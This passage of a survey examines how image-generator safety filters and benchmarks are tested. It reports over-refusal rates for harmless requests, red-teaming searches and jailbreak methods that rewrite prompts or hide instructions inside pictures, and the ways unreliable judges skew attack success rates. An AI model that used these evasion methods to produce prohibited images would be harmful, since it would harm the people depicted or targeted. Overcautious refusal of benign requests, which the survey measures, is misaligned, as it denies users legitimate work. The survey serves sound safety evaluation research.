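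The way many classifiers represent pictures offers a partial explanation. *USD* (2025) points out that earlier methods mostly judge a picture by its overall features, although the harm often lies in particular objects or people. If a classifier reduces a whole scene to one embedding, harmless surroundings also affect the result. The detector in *USD* instead analyses a scene as a set of objects and the relations between them. The explanation fits classifiers built on CLIP better than large vision-language models, which can examine parts of a picture separately.

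### Refusing harmless requests

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested image generators on both harmless and harmful requests, because a generator that refused everything would never produce a prohibited picture. They used a language model to write 4,600 harmless requests that sound risky, in nine categories, and tested five systems on samples from them. They also rewrote a smaller set of harmless requests as harmful counterparts. In the table, a system handled a harmful request safely if it refused or if a majority of three vision-language models judged its picture harmless.

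| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the programming interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Google's Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Across systems and categories, systems that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. The two DALL·E 3 rows show how much this balance can vary for a single image generator. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT used the same filters with a stricter policy. However, DALL·E 3's API refused fewer harmless requests than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and also handled more harmful ones safely. Changing a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better filter can reduce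 both.

The researchers kept requests that another model, Meta's Chameleon, had tended to refuse. The test therefore concentrates on borderline cases, and its refusal rates don't estimate how often the generators refuse everyday requests. One request was for an illustration of fireworks destroying structures in the video game Minecraft. FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3 refused it, while the other two image generators drew it.

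The errors depended on the type of filter. FLUX1.1 Pro, which relied on a classifier that checks the finished picture, refused 87% of harmless requests that sounded violent and 62% of those that sounded sexual, but it handled only 18% of harmful copyright requests safely. For illegal activities, both FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused a larger share of the harmless requests than of the harmful ones. Filters that do this are probably reacting more to alarming words or images than to the purpose of the request.

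A classifier's categories can group medical pictures with pornography. The documentation for Hive's *Visual Moderation*, a commercial classifier, puts textbook illustrations of genitalia in the same explicit class as sex acts and sex toys. It lists shirtless men and people in swimwear as suggestive. A customer who blocks the explicit class to keep out pornography may also block anatomical illustrations, even if the classifier applies its definitions perfectly.

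Automatic rewriting can reduce refusals of harmless requests, but it often changes their meaning. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rephrase harmless requests that sounded illegal, DALL·E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten requests kept their original meaning.

Developers have tried to refuse fewer requests. When OpenAI released 4o image generation in 2025, its head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. That approach makes filtering harder, because the same body part or symbol can be acceptable in one picture and prohibited in another.

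The main results of the two benchmarks also have no breakdown by language, so a low error rate on their requests does not show that a filter would work as well in Hindi or Arabic.

### When someone tries to defeat the filter

A filter's score on ordinary traffic is an average over the requests people usually send. Someone who wants a prohibited picture, however, looks for the filter's mistakes and can reuse any they find. A filter that fails on one ordinary request in 10,000 may therefore fail on most requests from a determined user.

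Xie and colleagues demonstrated this by using pictures that classifiers had missed to train a language model to rewrite new requests. The rewriting made evasion up to six times as likely. With DALL·E 3, the chance of getting a prohibited picture rose from 0 to over 50%, so a tester who had tried only the original requests would have given it a perfect score. The weaknesses carried over to other commercial systems, including Google's image generator Nano Banana and the video generators Sora and Veo 3.

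Testing a filter on old attacks is a poor substitute for this kind of test. One of the BERT-based filters that Jin and colleagues examined caught 98% of one set of recorded jailbreaks but only 23% of ordinary requests involving illegal activity. The recorded jailbreaks were probably not designed to defeat that filter.

However, changing a request enough to pass the filters often removes the harmful content too. Jin and colleagues also tested five automated attacks on image generators protected by both a prompt filter and an output classifier. In the test where the most altered requests passed both checks, 58.5% got through, but only 7% produced a harmful picture that matched the original request. The highest rate of such pictures for any combination of attack and image generator was 8.25%.

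## Benchmarks and searches for failures

Besides running benchmarks, testers can search for failures by choosing each new request based on what earlier ones produced. A benchmark's fixed set of requests allows a fair comparison between systems but goes out of date. A search can find failures that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but its success rate depends on how long it runs and is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see a prohibited picture.

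### How researchers build a fixed set

For *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) gathered about 70,000 prompts from public collections of what people had written for image and video generators. They sorted the prompts into three domains (toxicity, privacy and fairness), which they divided into 12 tasks and 44 categories. Toxicity includes sexual, hateful and violent pictures. Privacy covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property.

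Most of this material went into training ImageGuard, a vision-language model that scores new pictures. To make the training set, the researchers generated pictures from the requests, added real photographs and had people label about 68,000 pictures. Two annotators labelled each picture independently, and a third joined in when they disagreed. The test for image generators is much smaller, with 2,669 requests, of which 1,787 concern toxicity, 646 privacy and 236 fairness.

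Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose requests more strictly for *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. They began with 12,251 requests, had GPT-4o rewrite them more clearly and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o and human reviewers sorted the rest into 6 main categories and 14 subcategories based on the rules of seven companies and services. Finally, the team generated images with two open-weight models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded requests whose images lacked the intended content, leaving 6,432.

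For each request, people also described what made the resulting pictures prohibited. The judge, a small vision-language model, checks for that content instead of applying a general rule, and was correct about 92% of the time.

Discarding weak requests saves testers effort. In the researchers' comparison, 74% of the images generated from their requests were prohibited, compared with 51% for T2ISafety and 32% for I2P, the older set whose labels Jin and colleagues found unreliable. But this selection also guarantees high failure rates, especially for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which the researchers then included in their tests.

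### Results from open-weight models

Both teams tested only open-weight models. Li and colleagues report, for 15 models, the share of pictures that ImageGuard judged safe. For toxicity, this share ranged from 36% for VILA-U to 83% for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Stable Diffusion 3 is newer than SDXL but scored only 60%, and its 34% for privacy was the lowest of all.

Zhang and colleagues generated two pictures per request and counted a failure if at least one contained the prohibited content. Stable Diffusion 3 failed on 92% of requests, compared with 79% for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers suggest that stronger models fail more often because they follow instructions better. The way they selected requests may explain part of the gap, but HiDream, a capable model they didn't use in the selection, also failed on 90%.

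The two benchmarks give conflicting results for individual models. SDXL had the best toxicity score on T2ISafety but failed on 82% of the requests in T2I-RiskyPrompt. Li and colleagues list PixArt-α among the models more prone to producing sexual pictures, but Zhang and colleagues found that it failed on only 21% of requests for explicit pornography, the lowest rate of their eight models. They suspect that its developers trained it to avoid such content. A model's score, and even its rank, can therefore depend heavily on who chose the requests and the judge.

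These tests can also count an image as a failure when a company would not block it. T2I-RiskyPrompt treats a recognisable politician or a sword fight as prohibited content, although OpenAI's 2025 rules generally allowed violence in art and fiction.

Fairness needs a different measure. Li and colleagues requested pictures of people in neutral terms and measured how unevenly different groups appeared. If there are n groups and a share pᵢ of the people belongs to group i, the score is

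D = 1 + (Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

The score is 0 when all groups are equally common and 1 when everyone belongs to the same group. OpenAI found that 4o image generation drew 79% of people as male, a share that would score 0.26 for sex. For race, which the researchers divided into five groups, the scores ranged from 0.20 for Stable Diffusion 3 to 0.83 for PixArt-α. Equal shares are only one standard, since few countries have populations divided that way.

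### Commercial products

T2ISafety and T2I-RiskyPrompt contain no uploaded photographs and no conversations, and neither team used its benchmark to test a commercial product. Newer benchmarks cover some of what is missing.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2, xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0, Google's Nano Banana 2 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite. It used 669 requests for pictures that are dangerous because of what people can do with them, such as forged records or diagrams of harmful procedures. On average, the models refused 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%.

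A model that accepts a harmful request may still draw something useless, so three AI judges rated how fully each picture achieved the harmful purpose, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.46. GPT Image 2 refused most often, but when it complied, its pictures scored highest, at 4.93. On a sample of 300 pictures, the AI judges' scores agreed closely with those of human raters.

These results look much worse than OpenAI's. The company reported that prohibited pictures got past the safeguards on 1.64% of its test requests to Images 2.0. The choice of harms probably explains much of the difference, although the two tests may also have used different filters. Zhu and colleagues argue that older benchmarks concentrate on pornography, gore and other openly harmful pictures. OpenAI's figures for Images 2.5 fit that explanation, since the model's safeguards missed a far larger share of violations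 for wrongdoing than for sexual content.

### Photo editing

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the picture from that of the instruction. Its benchmark, EditSafetyBench, paired each of 330 harmless and 330 harmful pictures, in 11 categories, with the same nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 cases. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the picture's quality. Three would reduce harm, for instance by obscuring sensitive content, and three had a harmful purpose. Because every picture came with the same instructions, any consistent difference in refusals between harmful and harmless pictures must come from the pictures.

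Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 87.1% of the harmful instructions, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini blocked 81.6%. When a harmful picture came with a neutral instruction, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4% of the requests. If the instruction was harmful, it made almost no difference whether the picture was too. Gemini carried out 13.1% of such edits on harmless pictures and 12.7% on harmful ones. Both models also refused about a fifth of the requests to make a harmful picture less harmful.

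This is strong evidence that the safeguards of these two models responded mainly to text. The finding may not hold for newer products, because OpenAI now uses a model that examines the photograph and the request together. Whether a system should refuse to brighten a violent photograph is also debatable, since the photograph could come from a news report. Sexual pictures were an exception to the pattern, as Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to harmless pictures in that category but only 24.4% of edits to harmful ones.

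Other editing benchmarks test deliberate attacks. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that put the harmful instruction in the picture instead of the text. Its benchmark, IESBench, has 1,054 cases. The attacks succeeded 80.9% of the time against Google's Nano Banana Pro and 70.3% of the time against GPT Image 1.5.

Hou and colleagues counted any response other than a refusal as a success, so open-weight models without filters scored 100%. They also calculated the share of cases that produced a usable edit with a high harm score, which was 70.6% for both Nano Banana Pro and the open-weight model BAGEL. BAGEL had a higher success rate only because it had no means of refusing.

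*When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026) extends this kind of testing to newer commercial models, including GPT Image 2 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, with 766 cases in ten risk categories.

### Conversations

A user can also build up a harmful result over several messages. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested picture stories in which each picture looks harmless but the sequence conveys a hateful message. The researchers adapted 55 stories from posts on the message board 4chan and prepared each in two languages and three visual styles, producing a set of 330 versions called HatefulStoryPrompts. They ran every version three times on each of five Google and OpenAI models, 4,950 sessions in total.

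The models produced a full set of pictures in 4,717 sessions. Human annotators found that every model conveyed the hateful story in more than 80% of its completed sessions, and GPT Image 2 did so in 99.0%. These rates exclude failed sessions, so the success rate across all attempts is somewhat lower. Newer models tended to complete the stories more often than their predecessors, partly because they are better at keeping characters consistent across pictures.

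A benchmark that judges one picture at a time would miss this harm. Leng and colleagues also showed that a monitor can catch it by reading the whole conversation. Their monitor detected 97.3% of the hateful sessions that used only written requests and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones.

HatefulStoryPrompts has several turns, but the researchers wrote all the requests in advance. It therefore does not test what happens when a user reacts to a refusal by trying something else.

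Benchmarks for models that answer in text can isolate the effect of conversation length. *SafeMT* (2025) puts each of its 2,000 harmful questions about pictures into four dialogues, with two, four, six and eight turns. A tester can compare the four versions of a question to see whether a longer conversation weakens the safeguards. The stories in HatefulStoryPrompts differ in content as well as length, so they do not allow the same comparison.

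### Real people

Benchmarks that include real people mostly use famous ones. T2ISafety has a category for public figures, and T2I-RiskyPrompt has one for politicians. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) tests whether 14 models will draw celebrities, along with company logos and other protected material.

A model can often draw a celebrity from the name alone. But the victim of a fake nude is often a private person whom the model can't draw from a name, so the abuser uploads a photograph. EditSafetyBench includes uploaded images, but none of its 11 categories is specific to nonconsensual intimate imagery.

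The table shows what each set covers.

| Benchmark | Commercial models tested | Photo editing | Real people | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2ISafety | None | No | Public figures | No |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | None | No | Politicians | No |
| FVH-Bench | 11 | No | Forged identities and credentials | No |
| EditSafetyBench | 3 | Yes | No separate category | No |
| IESBench | 4 | Yes | Violations of individual rights | No |
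| HatefulStoryPrompts | 5 | No | Hate against groups | Yes |

### How fixed sets wear out

Fixed sets of requests are well suited to measuring the effect of a single change. When Li and colleagues applied MACE, a method for removing unwanted concepts, to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model's toxicity score on the same requests rose from 53% to 80%.

Developers can also easily prepare for a published set. Zhang and colleagues wrote a list of forbidden words tailored to their risk categories and used it to screen requests to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The failure rate fell from 79% to 12%, a far better result than Jin and colleagues got with their word list. Much of the improvement probably came from knowing what kinds of request to expect. An automated attack that replaced the forbidden words still got past the list in many categories. A developer who built such a list would score well on T2I-RiskyPrompt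 but still have a weak filter.

In the same experiment, failure rates were 66% and 51% with two older picture classifiers, much higher than with the word list or a text classifier. Zhang and colleagues conclude that harmful requests are easier to recognise than harmful pictures. Their results support this for the older classifiers, but they did not include a large vision-language model in the comparison, the kind of filter that did well on pictures in Jin and colleagues' tests.

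Fixed prompt sets also become outdated as image generators improve. When models could not write legible text, benchmark designers had little reason to include prompts for forged documents, which are now among the more useful things a criminal could request.

### Accidental and deliberate failures

A failure is accidental if a harmless request produces a prohibited picture, and deliberate if the user wanted the prohibited picture and got it past the safeguards. Testers need to know how often accidental failures occur among ordinary requests. For deliberate failures, the effort required matters more than their frequency, because a determined user can keep trying.

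Rare accidents take a large sample to measure. If p is the chance that an ordinary request fails, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

A tester would need to run about 30,000 ordinary requests without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 fails. That is more than ten times the number of requests in the T2ISafety test. At the scale of OpenAI's products, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 400,000 prohibited pictures a week.

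*ART* looks for harmless-sounding requests that produce harmful pictures, with the aim of protecting ordinary users. A language model writes the requests, and a vision-language model suggests changes after seeing each picture. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL without additional filters, the search succeeded on 56%, 58% and 63% of its requests respectively.

Each request that passed the text classifiers produced five pictures, which six image classifiers checked. The scoring was generous, because a request counted as a success if any classifier flagged any of its pictures.

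For comparison, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 captions of everyday photographs as prompts, and about 6% produced a flagged picture. This rate is closer to a measure of accidental failures than the search results are, although the researchers attribute it mainly to oversensitive classifiers.

The search shows that harmless-sounding requests can produce harmful pictures, but not how many people would write them. The program was designed to cause failures, while the users it was meant to represent are not trying to cause them. A malicious user could also send the same requests, since their harmless wording helps them pass a prompt filter. The request and the picture may therefore not be enough to tell whether a user caused a failure deliberately.

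The researchers also report case studies in which DALL·E 3 and Midjourney produced harmful pictures despite their filters, but these don't give a failure rate.

### When people write the requests

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) turned the search for failures into a public competition. Participants looked for requests that seemed safe but produced unsafe pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. For each request, the website showed up to 12 pictures, and participants could revise their wording and try again. In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried requests and 88 submitted failures.

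Five professional raters checked each of the round's 1,518 submissions. A participant earned 0.2 points for each rater who considered the request safe and the picture unsafe. Three or more raters made that judgment for only 342 submissions. According to the participants, about half of all submissions involved no particular attack technique, which suggests that some of the failures could also happen by accident.

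How often raters agreed with participants depended strongly on the type of harm. Participants labelled 821 pictures as sexually explicit, and at least three raters chose that label for 769 of them. Participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 pictures, but at least three raters did so for only 3, so a majority vote would have removed nearly all the reported bias from the results. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences influence what they recognise as a stereotype, and note that their 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants.

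The participants were not representative either. An estimated 57.5% were from North America, and hardly any were from Africa. One participant tried about 7,161 requests and supplied 37% of the submissions, so the researchers reduced that person's share in their analysis.

Participants submitted only what they considered failures, so the submissions cannot be used to estimate how often the models fail. Automatic text classifiers missed 69% of the submitted requests that the raters did not consider safe, while image classifiers missed 14% of the pictures that the raters did not consider safe. The text classifiers' task was unusually hard because participants had tried to write requests that looked harmless.

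### When machines expand human requests

People can find unusual failures, but they work slowly. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) therefore used four language models to write variations on 1,000 requests from the Adversarial Nibbler competition, with 250 each for sexual content, violence, bias and hate. The expansion, called Seed2Harvest, produced 27,650 new requests in about 12 hours of computing, while the competition had taken months.

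Seed2Harvest is less adaptive than the competition, because the language models were not shown the pictures their requests produced. It tested DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, all of them old by 2025, and scored more than 138,000 pictures with three classifiers. NudeNet flagged 31% of the pictures, compared with 41% for the original submissions. Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 36%, compared with 15%, and Q16 flagged 12%, compared with 18%.

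The researchers describe these rates as comparable, but participants had picked the original pictures because they seemed harmful, while the new sample included whatever the models produced. Similar rates could therefore mean that the new requests were more effective than the old ones. They could also reflect false alarms, since Stable Diffusion's checker looks for sexual concepts yet flagged 41% of the pictures from requests about bias and 40% of those from sexual requests.

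The new requests mention many more places, 535 compared with 58 in the original set. To measure variety, the researchers used Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to place i. Entropy is higher when there are more places and when the mentions are spread more evenly. It rose from 5.28 to 7.48, which is equivalent to going from about 39 equally common places to 179. Some of this increase was built in, because one of the seven strategies that the language models followed was to vary the location. The set is also about 28 times as large. Even so, it gives testers a way to look for regional stereotypes that a mostly North American group of participants might overlook.

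### Searches with a fixed budget

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that has the same aim as ART but needs no additional training. One AI model writes the requests, while another rates each request and its pictures and gives feedback. The search began with 30 harmless requests in each of 11 categories and revised them over 20 rounds, with three pictures per round. An attempt succeeded if the request passed a text filter and a judge flagged at least one picture.

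The researchers tested four open-weight models and a commercial service based on Stable Diffusion. They scored the results with three automated judges, then had three people assess 220 requests and pictures for each open-weight model. The table gives the success rates. The last column includes only successes that at least two of the three people agreed on.

| Image generator | Gemma 3 | LlavaGuard | Google SafeSearch | Human majority |
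|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.5% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.5% | 23.6% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% | 12.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.7% | 49.6% | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| Stable Diffusion commercial service | 50.5% | 38.0% | 1.2% | Not tested |

When Gemma 3 and LlavaGuard rated the images, the search succeeded about half as often on the safety-trained models as on the other two open-weight models. The human ratings did not show this difference. Gemma 3 also provided the feedback during the search, so the program may have learned partly to produce pictures that Gemma 3 flags. SafeSearch gave much lower figures, partly because it mainly detects adult content and violence.

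The success rate of any search also depends on how many attempts it allows. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, the rate kept rising for about 250 rounds, far more than the 20 in their main experiment. Even a program that learned nothing from its failures would be more likely to succeed with more attempts. If each independent attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, the 2,500 calls that Kharlapenko and colleagues allowed for the first phase of their search would give a 92% chance of at least one success. The same system could therefore seem very safe in a test with one attempt per request but very unsafe in a long search.

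## Whether reported success rates can be trusted

An attack's reported success rate depends on the judge as well as the number of attempts. A judge that misses most violations makes a dangerous system look safe, while one that flags harmless pictures counts failed attacks as successes. Kharlapenko and colleagues at the AI security company White Circle tested the judges used in earlier papers on their set of about 1,300 human-labelled pictures and found that some missed more than 90% of violations.

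### Judges against human labels

The researchers ran each judge at the threshold used in earlier papers and compared the results with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google vision-language model. They gave Gemini a strict written definition of each violation. They revised the definitions after looking at its mistakes in small trial runs, then left them unchanged. Gemini scored each picture from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.7 counted as a violation.

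The table gives precision and then recall for nudity on pictures from four commercial image generators.

| Judge | Leonardo.ai | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with definitions | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| NudeNet | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.71 / 0.24 |
| InternVL2, an open vision-language model | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.95 |
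| CLIP-NSFW, based on CLIP | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.77 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| Q16 | 0.58 / 0.87 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0.80 / 0.19 |

On DALL·E 3, NudeNet and Gemini were each correct in two-thirds of their flags, but NudeNet found only 8% of the violations, while Gemini found 70%. InternVL2 found 79% of the violations, but about two-thirds of its flags were false alarms.

NudeNet did much better on Leonardo.ai, which let far more nudity through. A likely reason is that a product with strong filters already blocks the pictures that a nudity detector recognises easily, so the violations that reach the user are mostly ones such detectors miss. A judge can therefore do well on ordinary nude pictures and still fail in tests of products with strong filters.

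Gemini's results depended heavily on the threshold. On a set of 582 pictures, raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but cut recall from 0.84 to 0.39. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a recall of only 0.30 with the same definitions and a threshold of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to judge or returned an error on 261 of the pictures, and GPT-4.1 refused to judge 242.

How many harmful pictures a judge model catches also depends on its instructions and the context it gets. Zhu and colleagues tested several judges on 500 harmful pictures, such as forged records, and 200 harmless ones in the same formats. Dedicated safety classifiers caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful pictures. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% with a general safety policy and 90.8% with specific conditions to check for each kind of harm, and it flagged none of the harmless pictures either way. Meta's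 Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% when given only the picture and 43% when given the request as well.

### From flags to violations

Precision and recall allow a rough estimate of how many violations a set of flags represents. If a judge flags F pictures with precision P and recall R, it has found F × P true violations, and these are a share R of the total. The total is therefore

violations ≈ F × P / R

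The same number of flags can represent very different amounts of nudity, depending on the detector. With the figures for DALL·E 3, ten flags from NudeNet imply about 84 violations (10 × 0.67 / 0.08), while ten from Gemini imply about 10 (10 × 0.67 / 0.70).

The estimate of 84 is very uncertain. The DALL·E 3 set had 53 violations among 189 pictures, and the published percentages imply that NudeNet flagged six pictures, four of them correctly. One or two more or fewer flags would change the estimate considerably.

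Precision also depends on how common violations are. They made up 28% of the DALL·E 3 set. If they made up only 1% of another set and each judge's error rates stayed the same, the precision of both judges would fall to about 5%. Ten flags from NudeNet would then imply six or seven violations in the set, including those it missed, instead of 84. Ten flags from Gemini would imply fewer than one. Precision would probably fall less in practice, because White Circle's set contained many borderline pictures, which cause more false alarms than everyday ones.

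A better method uses the judge's recall r and its false-alarm rate f, the share of harmless pictures that it flags. If π is the true share of violations, the judge will on average flag a share m:

m = rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (m − f) / (r − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an equivalent correction for any AI judge, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The correction works badly for a judge that hardly distinguishes harmful pictures from harmless ones. For NudeNet on DALL·E 3, r − f is only about 0.06, compared with about 0.57 for Gemini, so a small mistake in either of NudeNet's rates changes the result a lot.

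The judge's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks on two systems succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of the harmful results and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the reported success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. A reader would conclude that the second system is safer, although the two are equally safe.

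An automated judge's error rate can apparently differ greatly between image generators. NudeNet, a nudity detector, had a recall of 0.55 on images from Leonardo.ai and 0.05 on images from Nano Banana 2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to say whether they measured the judge's errors separately for each model and, if not, to justify that choice.

### How far people agree

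All these calculations treat the human label as the truth, but people often disagree about pictures. White Circle measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P̄ is the share of pairs of annotators who gave a picture the same label, averaged over all pictures. Pₑ is the agreement expected if annotators chose labels at random in the same overall proportions. It equals Σ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the share of all labels in category j. Kappa is 1 when all annotators agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance.

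Suppose annotators choose "no or weak violation" 60% of the time and the other two labels 20% each. Two of them would agree by chance on 44% of pictures (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). A kappa of 0.5 would mean they agreed on 72%, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on 57%.

Agreement between White Circle's annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, depending on the image generator. It was lower for four other categories, all measured on pictures from DALL·E 3: 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. Judgments in these categories often depend on context, such as whether a red liquid looks like blood. Gemini's precision was also lower in these categories, between 0.47 and 0.53, and some of its apparent errors may be cases on which people disagreed.

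The instructions probably contributed to the disagreement, because the annotators had no detailed rules or examples. Agreement was much higher in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a study of newer image generators in which two people labeled pictures used to choose a safety classifier. Their Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two people, was 0.786. Both had advanced degrees in computer science or a related field and had done similar work before, which may have made their judgments more alike.

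Even careful raters can disagree about whether a picture is safe. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people, spread across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, rate 1,000 pictures from the Adversarial Nibbler competition. Their agreement score was only 0.24, though it would be higher for typical pictures because the researchers favoured ones that had divided earlier raters.

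Some of the differences between raters followed demographic lines. When people rated how harmful they personally found a picture, a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The corresponding probability for Black and White raters was 0.57. These differences are modest, but whether a borderline picture counts as a success could depend on who is on the panel.

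### What counts as a success

The success rate also depends on how many pictures the tester makes per request. If every request has a 5% chance of a violation per picture, the chance of at least one violation is 14% over three pictures and 92% over 50. If 5% of requests always fail and the rest never do, the rate stays at 5% however many pictures the tester makes. With an average failure rate of 5% per picture, the rate over three pictures can therefore be anywhere from 5% to 14%.

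Some published comparisons count success differently for each attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper on text models that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The 89% figure was based on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the 31% figure on a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

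Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight text model, and collected 50 replies to each. At least one reply was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. A large comparison of attacks had reported an 88% success rate for the most effective method on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of an elaborate attack's apparent success may come from the number of attempts.

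Testing each request with a single picture can hide failures. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tested image generators that had been trained to stop producing certain content. Some requests seemed safe with the benchmark's fixed starting noise. When only the noise changed, the unwanted content returned in up to 55% of the pictures from those requests.

### Earlier attacks, scored again

Kharlapenko and colleagues reran several earlier attacks with published success rates of up to roughly 30% on commercial products. When Gemini or people judged the results, the rates fell to near zero.

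RPG-RT, a 2025 method that trains a language model to write requests, had a published success rate of 31.33% on DALL·E 3. In White Circle's run, NudeNet counted it as successful on 17 of 33 requests, or 52%, while Gemini flagged only three violations in 990 attempts, or 0.3%. Comparing these percentages exaggerates the difference, because the first is per request and the second is per attempt. The three violations came from at most three requests, so Gemini's rate per request was at most 9%.

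RPG-RT was trained on NudeNet's classifications, so it could learn to produce harmless pictures that NudeNet wrongly flags as violations. In a test on a local model, another method's success rate was 100% according to its own judge and 0% according to Gemini. Training RPG-RT on Gemini's scores instead raised its success rate to 1.7% of attempts, but Gemini was then both the training signal and the judge.

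Some low scores have causes other than poor judges. Three other methods succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on older open-weight models, close to their published rates, but 0% of the time on DALL·E 3, even according to their own judges. Their success on weakly protected models did not carry over to a commercial product, but this does not mean the original measurements were wrong.

White Circle's own search program, RISE, found real violations. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one nude picture in three attempts, first as judged by Gemini and then after people checked the pictures.

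| Image generator | Gemini | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Human reviewers rejected between 35% and 45% of the successes Gemini counted. Even so, RISE clearly did better than RPG-RT. If 13.3% of requests to DALL·E 3 produced at least one explicit picture in three attempts, at least 4.4% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.3% for RPG-RT.

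Research on image generators overstated the success of some attacks because the attack programs learned to exploit the automated judge's mistakes. It also missed real failures because detectors such as NudeNet overlooked most of the nudity that got past strong filters.

For the other categories, the researchers could not check every flagged picture, so in most cases they multiplied the success rate based on Gemini's judgments by Gemini's precision on a labelled sample. On Nano Banana 2, this reduced the rate for graphic violence from 54.9% to 20.9%, but the rate for self-injury only from 50.5% to 47%. The correction accounts for false alarms but not for violations that Gemini missed.

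The study has several weaknesses. Its annotators came from the research team itself. The researchers chose many of the pictures by Gemini's score, deliberately favoring high-scoring ones, which probably inflated Gemini's recall. They had to rebuild some rival methods without the original code or data, and their versions may have been weaker than the originals. White Circle also has a commercial interest in showing that existing safeguards and tests fall short.

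These problems affect the comparison with rival methods more than the finding that the products failed, because people checked the images and confirmed the violations. The exact rates are less certain. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the commercial products. DALL·E 3, which did worst of the three in the table, dates from 2023, and OpenAI and Google have both released newer image generators than those tested.

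### When the filter is also the judge

Researchers sometimes use the same classifier to make an image generator safer and to measure whether that worked. Suppose a company uses NudeNet to block nude pictures, and out of 100 it blocks 8 and lets 92 through. If a tester then checks those 92 with NudeNet at the same threshold, NudeNet flags none of them, and the tester reports a failure rate of 0%.

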